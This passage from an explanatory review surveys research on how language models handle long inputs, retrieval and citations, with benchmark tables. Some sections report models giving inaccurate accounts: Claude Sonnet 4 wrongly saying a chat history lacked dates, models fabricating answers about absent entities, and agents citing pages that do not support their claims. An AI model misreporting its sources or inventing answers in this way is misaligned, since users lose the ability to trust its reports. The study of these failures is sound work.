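| Compressed | One instruction per turn, with recent history and a record of the current state | × 0.50 |
| Padded | All the instructions in a single prompt | × 0.67 |

The last column converts the slopes in the study (−0.44, −0.69 and −0.40). At these rates, for example, a model that succeeded 90% of the time at 2 steps would succeed about 61% of the time at 32 steps with the full history and 36% with the compressed one. The difference between those two conditions was statistically significant. Success declined at about the same rate in the natural and padded conditions, although it started lower in the padded one.

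Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the context. The experiment doesn't fully separate the two, because the natural and padded inputs also get longer as the number of steps rises. The compressed condition keeps the input short, but it also removes information that the model may need. Shortening the history made these models worse, though long inputs could still be harmful in themselves.

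The errors also weren't independent. In the longer runs, accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third, and models rarely recovered after a mistake. In a separate task, models had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool at each step. Seven of the nine models succeeded every time with two steps, but none succeeded in more than a third of attempts with 16 steps.

The models included GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, which are all much weaker than current ones, so these rates are poor evidence of how an agent would perform in late 2026. The compressed condition also used a fixed rule to decide what to keep, instead of a summary written by a model. That may be one reason the result looks worse than that of Salle and colleagues, who found that frequent compaction caused no measurable loss for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Another possible reason is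 that their agents could reread their own files, while Mittal's models had only the history that remained.

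## Why models make poor use of long inputs

A model can miss a clause even when compaction hasn't removed it from the context window. A model's effective context length is the longest input on which it still performs a given task well. This is often much shorter than the advertised window and depends on the task. A model might find a phone number in 500,000 tokens but fail to notice that two invoices in 50,000 tokens contradict each other.

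Advertised context windows grew from 512 tokens in 2017 to as many as 2 million in 2026, according to *The Cognitive Divergence* (Eliav, 2026). These figures measure only how much text a system accepts.

### Why one planted sentence is a weak test

The best-known check is the needle-in-a-haystack test. A tester hides one sentence, the needle, in a long, unrelated text, often essays by Paul Graham, and asks the model about that sentence. In one version, the needle gives a "special magic number" for a certain word, and the tester asks for that number using the needle's wording, so the model only has to match the words and copy the number.

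*One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), which tests models on whole novels, argues that the needle-in-a-haystack test is a poor stand-in for real work and that a single sentence can't hold much evidence. The needle is also easier to find than a clause in a contract, because it has nothing to do with the text around it, while the clause sits among dozens of similar ones.

### Lost in the middle

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) used a more realistic task in *Lost in the Middle*. They gave models 2,655 questions from real Google searches, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. They moved that passage around and kept everything else the same.

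Accuracy was usually highest when the passage containing the answer came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle, which gives a U-shaped curve. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 56.1% of the questions correctly with no passages and 88.3% when it received only the right one. With 20 or 30 passages and the right one in the worst position, it scored lower than it did with no passages. These inputs were short, since 30 passages of at most 100 tokens come to only about 3,000 tokens.

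GPT-3.5 Turbo performed almost identically with a 4,000-token window and a 16,000-token window on inputs that fitted both, so the larger window didn't help. Increasing the number of retrieved passages from 20 to 50 also helped little, improving GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by about 1.5% and Claude 1.3's by about 1%.

Position also affects later models, but often in a different pattern. *HELMET* (2024) placed the answer at six depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best when the answer was near the end, and in long inputs they often did better when it was in the middle than at the start. In 2025 the company Chroma tried 11 positions in a needle test with 18 newer models and found no notable differences. But when it asked models to copy a long run of one repeated word with a single odd word in it, they placed the odd word most accurately if it came near the beginning. It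 is therefore unsafe to assume either that models handle the middle of an input worst or that position has no effect.

### RULER and NoLiMa

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) keeps the artificial haystack but makes the task harder. Some of its 13 tasks hide several needles, and the model has to return all of them or pick the right one. Others require the model to follow a chain of variables (X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and so on), find the most common words in a list, or answer a question from one passage among many.

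RULER tested 17 models at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. A model's effective length was the longest at which its average score stayed above 85.6%, the older Llama 2 7B's score at 4,000 tokens. All 17 models advertised at least 32,000 tokens, but only half stayed above that score at 32,000.

| Model | Advertised window | Effective length | Score at 4K | Score at 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
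| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1M | over 128K | 96.7% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4 | 128K | 64K | 96.6% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128K | 64K | 96.5% | 66.6% |
| Yi 34B | 200K | 32K | 93.3% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3 70B, extended by GradientAI | 1M | 16K | 95.1% | 72.1% |
| LWM 7B | 1M | under 4K | 82.3% | 65.0% |

Nearly all of these models had done almost perfectly on the plain needle test, but they made various errors on the harder tasks. When the whole haystack consisted of similar needles, Yi 34B lost about 40 points at 256,000 tokens and often returned a value located near the correct one. When asked for the most common words in a list, Mistral 7B sometimes answered with words that are common in English generally, such as "the" and "an". In the question-answering tasks, Yi's score fell towards its score with no documents, partly because it relied less on the supplied text.

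RULER's questions still share words with the text that answers them. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removed that overlap. In one example, the question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle is a sentence about Yuki living next to the Kiasma museum. To answer, the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. By Chroma's count, 72.4% of NoLiMa's question-needle pairs need outside knowledge of this kind, so a low score can reflect missing knowledge as well as a failed search.

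The two benchmarks also set different passing marks for effective length, so a reported length is hard to interpret without knowing both the task and the mark. NoLiMa uses the longest input at which a model keeps at least 85% of its own score on short inputs. If we applied that rule to LWM's results on RULER, with its score at 4,000 tokens as the baseline, its effective length would be 16,000 tokens instead of under 4,000.

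Small open models still do badly on NoLiMa. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B scored 30.6% at 4,000 tokens and 4.0% at 32,000. On a question-answering task over the same range, its score fell only from 85.2% to 75.4%.

### Context rot

This decline is popularly called context rot, after Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025). Chroma makes a search database for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in shorter prompts, but it published its code. Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3. In its needle tests, it kept the question and the needle the same and changed only the surrounding text, so that the questions did not get harder as the inputs got longer.

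In every experiment, performance fell as the input got longer. It fell faster when the needle's wording was less like the question's, even though the better models handled the same needle-question pairs well in short inputs.

Chroma also added distractors, sentences on the same topic that don't answer the question. Models had to find the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate. The needle contained that advice, which was to write every week, while one distractor contained advice from a college professor. A single distractor lowered performance, four lowered it further, and the drop grew as the input got longer. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 tended to respond that they could find no answer. The GPT models gave confident wrong answers more often than any other model family.

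All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the haystack's sentences into random order than when it left the essays intact. This is hard to explain. A needle may stand out less in well-organized text, but one would expect it to stand out more, because it interrupts a coherent essay.

The most realistic test used 306 questions about earlier conversations between a user and an assistant. Each model answered once with the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the model families did much better with the short version. In one case the user asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and planting tomato saplings. Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat history didn't give the dates, but it did, so the reply was a faithfulness error even though it looked like a careful abstention.

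Letting models reason before answering helped with both versions, but a gap between them remained. The full history requires a model to find the relevant messages and then work out the answer, so this test can't show which step failed.

### Whether length alone does harm

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate finding information in a long input from using it. They split short problems into a description and a question and put filler in between. The model had to repeat the description and question word for word in one run and solve the problem in another. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B repeated 970 of 1,000 problems exactly with 30,000 tokens of input, the same number as without filler, but its accuracy in solving problems fell from 63.2% to 39.0%.

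The researchers then made the filler less distracting. They replaced the essays with whitespace, moved the whitespace in front of the problem so that nothing separated the description from the question, and finally masked the filler. Masking prevents the attention heads from using the filler, but the filler still takes up positions in the input. The table shows how many percentage points Llama 3.1 8B lost at 30,000 tokens.

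| Filler | Adding 3 of 50 listed numbers | School mathematics (GSM8K) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays in between | 85.0 | 12.3 | 24.2 |
| Whitespace in between | 48.0 | 7.0 | 20.2 |
| Whitespace in front | 20.0 | 7.1 | 19.4 |
| Masked filler in between | 50.0 | 19.6 | 21.1 |

Du and colleagues conclude that longer inputs hurt performance even when a model can find everything it needs. The MMLU column is the best evidence for this. The addition task is weaker evidence because exact repetition also fell by 17 points with essays, so failure to find the numbers could explain some of the 85-point loss. A model that can repeat a text when asked also may not use it when answering. The MMLU prompt asked for only the number of the right option, so the model had no room to restate the problem first.

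Larger commercial models lost less accuracy. With 30,000 whitespace tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K and 1 on MMLU, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 on GSM8K and lost 4 on MMLU. The published figures for Claude are identical for two tasks, which suggests a mistake in the table.

The study also tested a simple remedy in which the model first copies out the relevant passages, then answers from a new prompt containing only those passages and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral 7B's score on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on RULER's question-answering tasks, where it had less room to improve. The method depends on the model copying the right passages. If it leaves out an exception to a rule, it has to answer without that exception.

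### Position and diluted attention

One proposed cause is position bias, which appears to start in pretraining. Liu and colleagues found the U-shaped curve even in models without instruction training. The position encoding may contribute. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation* adjusts the rotary encoding according to the question, which raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000. Even with this adjustment, the model lost about half its score between those two lengths.

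Another explanation is that longer inputs dilute attention. Nikolay Savinov of Google DeepMind said in May 2025 that a model has to divide its attention among all the tokens it receives, according to The Decoder. An attention head's weights always add up to one, so extra tokens can reduce the share that goes to the tokens that contain the answer.

In the earlier example, the token "60" had a score of 4, ten other tokens had scores of 0, and "60" received 85% of the weight. With 1,000 other tokens at 0, it would get only 5%, but if those 1,000 tokens scored −5, it would get 89%. Adding a single rival with a score of 4 to the original ten tokens would reduce the weight on "60" to 46%. Thousands of tokens to which a head gives very low scores may therefore do less harm than one that looks like the answer.

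### Competition from similar passages

Yinuo Liu tested this in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) on five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each input contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the river's code. The rest of the input was either neutral filler (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or statements in the same form using 51 different nouns.

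With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B was still right 96–99% of the time at 32,000 tokens. With competing statements, its accuracy was 11–21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Liu also measured how much weight the relevant attention heads gave to the key sentence. Across about 126,000 trials, that weight explained 35–58% of the variation in how much probability the right answer lost, depending on the model, while length explained 2–8%.

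The study shows that neutral text can be nearly harmless in a simple search. Its evidence on competing statements is less clear, because some of them gave the river a different code. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, the models were right 97–100% of the time when the input had no such contradiction and 25–52% of the time when it had at least one. At 32,000 tokens, an average input contained about 50 rival codes for the same noun. Nothing in the text marked 4821 as the true code, so a careful human reader couldn't have chosen it reliably either. The best response would have been to point out the contradiction.

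Statements about other nouns made almost no difference, but Liu could measure this only in short inputs, because every input of 4,096 tokens or more contained a contradiction. Chroma's tests with distractors and RULER's tests with haystacks of similar needles are better evidence that similar text hurts performance, because in those tests only one sentence answered the question.

Liu's results also weaken the case that length alone hurts. Masking the neutral filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, although the same filler did no damage when left unmasked. This is probably because masking creates long gaps in the position numbers, which do not occur in training. On MMLU, the model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with 4,096 tokens of whitespace. Masked text and whitespace, both of which Du and colleagues used as filler,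 therefore cause problems apart from length. Liu did not test unmasked neutral text on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens, so longer inputs might still harm reasoning.

### Too few long training examples

A model might also use long inputs badly because its training rarely required it to use them well. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) argues that ordinary long-text training doesn't teach a model that any position can hold crucial information. The researchers built synthetic inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens in which the answer depended on one or more segments of about 128 tokens. After training on them, Mistral 7B lost much less information from the middle of long inputs.

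Training a model on longer texts doesn't ensure that it will use long inputs well. In RULER's tests, a version of LWM trained on inputs of up to a million tokens did worse at 256,000 tokens than a version trained on up to 512,000. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that the million-token version had too little training to adjust to its new position encoding.

These causes can occur together. For example, better training could lower the scores that attention heads assign to distractors, which would leave more weight for the answer.

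### Searches that end too early

An agent that researches a question on the web builds up a long input from search results, pages and its own reasoning. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied how such searches end. They tested four leading open models (GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0, Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax-M2.5), with context windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens, on three benchmarks of hard search questions. They left out closed models because the developers of those models usually hide the reasoning.

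In many runs, the agent either gave up or gave a wrong answer while admitting in its reasoning that some of the clues didn't fit. On BrowseComp, the hardest of the three benchmarks, this happened in 45–58% of runs, compared with 14–26% on the other two. None of the BrowseComp runs ended because the agent had filled its window or reached the limit of 100 turns.

One question was who governed a certain state in 2005. The state had the lowest population density in its country, shared its state bird with another state and had a border of more than 800 km with a neighbour. The agent answered Frank Murkowski, then governor of Alaska, after noting that Alaska doesn't border another US state. It suggested that the question might contain errors. The right answer was Shilendra Kumar Singh, then governor of a state in India.

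Hard questions lead to longer searches and more failures, so a link between length and failure proves little on its own. But these endings were also common in failed runs on questions that a model usually got right, and they became more frequent as failed attempts accumulated, even among runs of similar length. Telling the agent to keep searching barely reduced their share, from 58.2% to 57.8% for GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp.

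Changing what stayed in the window helped much more. Xia and colleagues compared seven ways of doing this, with these results on BrowseComp:

| Method | Qwen3.5 correct | Qwen3.5 gave up or unsure and wrong | Qwen3.5 no answer by the limit | GLM-4.7 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 35.0% | 53.4% | 0% | 33.8% |
| Summarize at 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 2.4% | 38.0% | 49.0% |
| Summarize every 10 turns | 46.6% | 1.8% | 38.4% | 44.0% |
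| Summarize when progress stalls | 45.8% | 4.6% | 37.0% | 46.8% |
| Drop all tool results but the last | 44.6% | 19.4% | 17.0% | 46.0% |
| Drop tool results older than 3 turns | 43.8% | 33.8% | 4.2% | 42.0% |
| Same, plus summaries | 48.2% | 16.2% | 17.6% | 44.6% |
| Give subtasks to sub-agents | 54.0% | 6.4% | 30.4% | 44.0% |

Every method raised accuracy by 8 to 19 points. The agents also worked much longer. Qwen3.5 made about 22 tool calls per question when it kept everything and 41 to 58 with the other methods, so part of the gain comes from extra searching. Summaries nearly eliminated the early endings, but most of those runs then reached the turn limit without an answer. That is still an improvement for a user who would rather get no answer than a doubtful name.

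Sub-agents, which work in separate windows and return only their findings, were the best method for Qwen3.5 and GLM-5.0, but for the weaker GLM-4.7 they had the lowest average of the seven methods across the three benchmarks. In Mittal's step-by-step tasks, however, shortening the history made models less reliable. One likely reason for the difference is that a search history is mostly dead ends, while Mittal's models needed their earlier results to continue.

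Xia and colleagues also used the agents' admitted doubts to improve accuracy. They ran each question eight times, discarded the runs that ended in doubt or without a clear answer, and took the most common remaining answer. This gave Qwen3.5 an average accuracy of 69.4%, compared with 64.9% when taking the most common answer from all eight runs. But its confident answers were not always right, with accuracy of 98% on one benchmark and only 69% on another.

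### Long inputs in late 2026

Newer benchmarks use whole documents instead of planted sentences. In AA-LCR, which Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced in August of that year, a model reads about 100,000 tokens across several documents and has to combine information from different places. A newer medical benchmark, MLCR-AA, uses long and fragmented patient records of the type that insurance reviewers work through. Artificial Analysis lists these accuracy scores at maximum effort:

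| Model | Accuracy on MLCR-AA |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 98.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 98.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 96.7% |

The best models have little room left to improve in accuracy on this benchmark. The main score is stricter because a response must be complete and must not contradict the record. A summary that correctly describes nine of a patient's ten injuries could be accurate but still fail because it omits the tenth.

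Finding one sentence that shares its wording with the question is also largely solved, and many models could do it by 2024. Telling similar passages apart in very long inputs is harder. The benchmark MRCR tests this by hiding several near-identical requests in a long conversation and asking for a particular one, such as the third. LLM Stats' *MRCR 1M* lists a best score of 0.835 out of 1 at about a million tokens, from DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max. The list covers only three models, so others may do better, but 0.835 is much further from a perfect score than typical results on the single-sentence test.

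## False statements about documents the model has been given

Even a million-token window is too small for many archives. The usual solution is retrieval, in which software searches the archive for relevant passages and puts only those in the context window. Suppose a company has 3,000 contracts, and an employee asks its chatbot how much notice the company must give to end its contract with Dunmore Packaging, an invented supplier. The original contract says 30 days, but a later amendment changed this to 60.

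### From the archive to an answer

Retrieval has five steps, and each can lead to a wrong answer:

1. **Split.** The software cuts every contract into chunks, often about a paragraph long. A cut can separate "30 days" from a heading that limits the clause to the first year.
2. **Search.** An embedding model turns the question and each chunk into lists of numbers, and the software ranks the chunks by how closely their numbers match the question's. Contracts with other suppliers use nearly the same words, so a chunk from one of them may rank first.
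3. **Select.** The software keeps the top few chunks, for example ten. The original clause may be among them while the amendment is not.
4. **Place.** The software puts these chunks in the window without the pages around them. If both clauses arrive without dates, the model can't tell which one applies.
5. **Answer and cite.** The model writes an answer and names its source. It may correctly say 60 days but cite the original contract, which says 30.

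*Contract2Plan* (2026) proposes a system for planning purchases from supplier contracts. The paper warns that chunking can remove headers that state which dates, regions or products a clause covers, and that an index may not record that an amendment replaces the base agreement. It recommends storing each clause with its header and version.

Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, measured how often a search picks the wrong document. In a collection of 362 non-disclosure agreements, which are almost identical apart from details such as names and dates, over 95% of the retrieved chunks came from the wrong agreement. For a question about whether Evelozcity's agreement let the recipient independently develop similar information, the search returned the title of another company's agreement.

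The researchers had a model summarize each document in about 150 characters and put that summary at the start of every chunk. The search then found the right Evelozcity clause. Across four types of legal document, the summaries roughly halved the share of retrieved chunks that came from the wrong document. Summaries that followed legal experts' instructions contained more useful detail but worked no better overall. For Evelozcity, they led the search to the opening paragraph of the right agreement instead of the relevant clause. The study tested only the search, so it doesn't show how many wrong answers these mistakes would cause.

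Selection is a particular problem when an answer depends on several passages. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, used questions that each needed two to four facts from different news articles. The top ten chunks contained at least one of these facts for 82% of the questions, but all of them for only 19%. One would expect such a gap from simple probability. If a question needs three passages and the search has an independent 50% chance of finding each, it finds at least one 87.5% of the time and all three 12.5% of the time. In the Dunmore case, the system needs both the original clause and the amendment. If it finds only the clause, nothing in the window shows that an amendment exists.

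### When a passage contradicts what the model learned

A model that receives only the 30-day clause will probably answer "30 days", because current models usually accept the claims in a supplied passage. Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested this in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* with 450 factual questions, mostly about creative works such as films. Each question came with one confidently worded false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director. The table shows how often five models gave the false answer.

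| Model | False sentence alone | After the model gave its own answer | Same, best-known subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

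Models followed the false sentence less often if they had already answered the question themselves, especially when the subject was well known. Instructions made the largest difference. On a subset of 100 questions, all five models followed the false sentence about 100% of the time when told to use only the document. The last column shows their results on the same questions when they were warned that the document might contain errors and told to rely on their own knowledge.

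These figures partly reflect missing knowledge, because the models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly without a document. Real documents are also longer and less direct than a single false sentence. Earlier studies that Jeripity Venkata reviews report very different results. One found that models kept their learned answer about 47% of the time when researchers swapped a name in an existing passage, and another found that they followed fluent, specially written passages about 96% of the time. A passage with a swapped name may contain other details that reveal the change, though the new experiment did not test this explanation.

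"Use only the document" is usually the right instruction for a private contract, but it doesn't prevent wrong answers when the search returns an outdated clause or another supplier's contract.

### Asking about things that are not there

If a user asks about a contract with Dunmore and the archive has none, the chatbot should say so. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested whether models do this over 4,264 runs that processed 172 billion tokens.

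Roig, who works at the company Kamiwaza AI, used a program to fill a database with invented entities and facts, then turned them into documents with templates. Because the correct answers were known in advance, scoring did not require a second model as a judge. Some questions asked for a fact from one document, and others required counting, adding or comparing across several. A third group asked about an entity that appeared in none of the documents, or about a detail that a particular document left out. The fabrication rate is the share of questions in this third group, not of all questions, for which the model made up an answer.

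The study covered 35 open models with 1 to 480 billion weights. All 35 worked with inputs of 32,000 tokens, 26 also with 128,000, and 11 also with 200,000. The table gives each model's best result across the temperature settings and types of hardware tested.

| Model | Accuracy at 32K | 128K | 200K | Fabrication rate at 32K | 128K | 200K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.4% | 87.4% | – | 1.2% | 3.2% | – |
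| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.5% | 90.5% | – | 6.4% | 7.4% | – |
| MiniMax M2 | 95.3% | 89.3% | – | 6.6% | 7.2% | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 93.9% | 87.9% | 82.7% | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 93.3% | 85.8% | 37.7% | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.5% | 63.9% | 61.6% | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6% | 38.4% | – | 41.67% | 53.89% | – |

Of the 26 models tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, 25 were less accurate at the longer length, and the median loss was 10.4 percentage points. Among the accurate models, DeepSeek V3.1, MiniMax M2 and Qwen3 Next held up best, losing 5 to 6 points of accuracy while their fabrication rates rose by about a point or less. But a model that does well at one length can do much worse at a longer one. GLM 4.7 lost only 3.2 points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, then another 26 by 200,000.

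Longer inputs also contained more documents, which made questions about several documents harder. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B answered about 93% of both single-document and multi-document questions correctly. At 200,000 tokens, it answered 82% of single-document questions and 61% of multi-document questions correctly. Overall accuracy therefore reflects both input length and question difficulty.

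Models that were good at finding facts in a document were not necessarily good at recognizing when a fact was missing. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air both answered about 90% of the single-document questions correctly, but Llama's fabrication rate was 49.5% and GLM's was 3.4%. The two models would score about the same on a benchmark in which every question has an answer. A model's family predicted its fabrication rate better than its size did, which suggests that the difference comes from training.

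Roig also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. A lower temperature favours the most likely tokens, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely one. Developers often set the temperature to 0 in the hope of more factual answers.

A temperature of 0 gave the most accurate answers in 60% of the 90 combinations of model, input length and hardware, usually by a small margin. Fabrication was lower at a higher temperature in 48 of the 90, close to an even split. Temperature had its clearest effect on endless loops, where a model repeats itself until it reaches the output limit. With 128,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B looped in 14% of responses at a temperature of 0 and in 2% at a temperature of 1. For GLM 4.7 at 200,000 tokens, the rate was 48 times higher at 0, but still only 2.6% of responses.

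Roig ran the experiments around the end of 2025 and included no Claude, GPT or Gemini models, so the rates can't be applied to the leading models of late 2026. The documents were all in English and came from templates. The best case is optimistic because it uses the temperature that worked best for each model, which a deployer would have to find by testing.

### Retrieval or a long window

If the documents fit in the context window, a deployer can include them in full instead of using a search to retrieve relevant passages. This avoids leaving out passages that the search would miss, but it costs more than retrieval, which keeps the input short. The model must also find the relevant passage among much irrelevant text, which models often do less well as inputs grow.

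Banerjee and colleagues compared long context windows with retrieval on questions about research papers. For each question, the long-window method gave the model 11 papers in full, while retrieval gave it only the top three paragraphs from the same papers. On the 38 questions that had an answer, the long window did better for all five commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. It scored 0.59 to 0.70 out of 1, against 0.51 to 0.57 for the better of two versions of retrieval. The gaps of 0.05 to 0.13 amount to only two to five questions, but the long window also did better in a larger test with three open models.

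One reason is that the questions identified a paper by an author's surname or a few words of its title, and a paragraph from the middle of the paper rarely contains either. The same problem arises with the Dunmore question if the supplier's name appears only on the first page of the contract. Adding titles and abstracts to the retrieved paragraphs improved the scores of four of the five models.

The difference was smaller in *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences*, a 2026 study of questions about credit card agreements. It reports 75.5% accuracy with the whole agreement and 72.9% with retrieved excerpts, which lowered accuracy mainly by leaving out details of the contract.

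*When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) concludes that retrieval suits questions whose evidence is in a few places, provided the search is accurate, while a long context window suits evidence spread across many documents. This fits Chroma's finding that models did better when given only the relevant parts of a chat history. *Route Before Retrieve* (2026) reports that on the LaRA benchmark, weaker models benefited more from retrieval and stronger ones from long windows. Models did better at reasoning and comparison with long windows, and better at declining questions that the documents don't answer with retrieval.

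That last advantage may partly come from declining too often. In Banerjee and colleagues' test, models given retrieved paragraphs declined 24–40% of answerable questions, compared with 13–18% for models given the full papers. This made retrieval look about as good as providing the full papers once unanswerable questions counted towards the score.

The choice also depends on the size of the archive. Banerjee and colleagues' news collection contained 1.2 million tokens, more than the leading models can take in at once. For the Dunmore question, a sensible compromise would be to search for the right contract, then put the whole contract and its amendments in the context window.

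### Why a real citation may not support its sentence

A citation lets the employee check the answer, and asking for one can also make the answer more accurate. In a hard search test with inputs of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, Claude Sonnet and Gemini models were 9 to 19 percentage points more accurate when Banerjee and colleagues asked them to cite the relevant lines. GPT-OSS-120B did not improve.

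Unlike the invented cases that lawyers have cited in court, a citation can also point to a real page that doesn't support the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, studied reports by agents that search the web and link to their sources. They checked whether each link worked, then had a language model judge whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the sentence. These are the results for five of the 14 models:

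| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

More searching lowered the share of supported sentences. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages.

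These figures may overstate the problem. If several sentences came before a citation, the software counted the citation as covering all of them, though it may apply to only some. An unsupported sentence can also be true. Still, a reader who opens a link and sees the expected topic has learned little about whether the page supports the sentence.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined how claims and citations come apart in three research systems. In these systems, some agents search and take notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Hirsch and colleagues distinguish four errors that an agent can make:

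- It writes something that its input doesn't support.
- It relies on a note that has no citation.
- It uses a cited note but drops the citation.
- It keeps some of the necessary citations but not all.

Agents that summarized one document at a time made such errors in about 1–15% of the sentences sampled. In AI-Q, a system from Nvidia, the agent that summarized all the results of a search together made them in 62%. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. The automatic labels matched human ones on 76% of a small sample, so these percentages are approximate. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited notes, and giving it the original snippets instead of another agent's notes, raised the share of supported claims by about 5 percentage points.

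Models can leave out citations even without other agents involved. Banerjee and colleagues report that in a test where the answer depended on two sentences, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the main one 65% of the time and the other 21% of the time. GPT-5 cited each at least 95% of the time. For Dunmore, a missing second citation could mean the employee never sees the amendment.

### Checking each claim against its source

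Software can also compare an answer with its source before anyone reads it. HallDetect, which Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) describe in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into separate claims.
2. The software cuts the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, which gives 31 overlapping passages of different lengths.
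3. A smaller model estimates the probability that each passage supports a claim and the probability that it contradicts it. The claim's score is the highest support minus the highest contradiction, which may come from different passages.
4. If any claim scores zero or less, the software flags the whole answer. Otherwise it takes the geometric mean of the scores and flags the answer if that is below 0.5.

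Suppose an answer about Dunmore makes three claims. The document clearly supports the first two, which score 0.9 and 0.8. It neither supports nor contradicts the third, that Dunmore dates from 1987, which scores 0.02. The geometric mean is the cube root of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.02, or 0.24, so the software flags the answer. An ordinary average would be 0.57, and the answer would pass.

The method could flag a correct answer if the source includes both an original clause and its amendment. The amendment strongly supports "60 days" and the original strongly contradicts it, so the score is close to zero.

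*Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (Zhang, Wang and Meng, 2025) measured the accuracy of another checker, HHEM, a small classifier that gives a whole text one score for consistency with its source. On question answering, HHEM was right 76.9% of the time, catching 67.2% of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flagging 13.4% of the good ones. Adding a step that checks whether the answer addresses the question with specific facts raised accuracy to 82.2%.

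When most answers are right, even a modest rate of false alarms can make most warnings wrong. If 100 of 1,000 answers contained hallucinations, HHEM would catch about 67 of them at these rates but also flag about 121 answers without hallucinations. Only about 36% of its warnings would be correct.

HHEM did much worse on summaries, where its accuracy was 55.8% and it caught only 32.2% of the hallucinated ones. A single wrong number hardly lowers the score of a summary that is otherwise correct. When Zhang and colleagues combined HHEM with a method that checks smaller segments, the combination caught as many as 54.4%, but it also flagged more of the good summaries.

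*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) reports a manual audit of a claim-by-claim checker. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory, GPT-4.1-mini compared each claim with passages retrieved from the guidelines, and the system rewrote the claims that failed the check. Of the checker's 606 flags, 284 were for real hallucinations, 235 were mistakes by the checker, and 87 involved differences between sources or between editions of a guideline.

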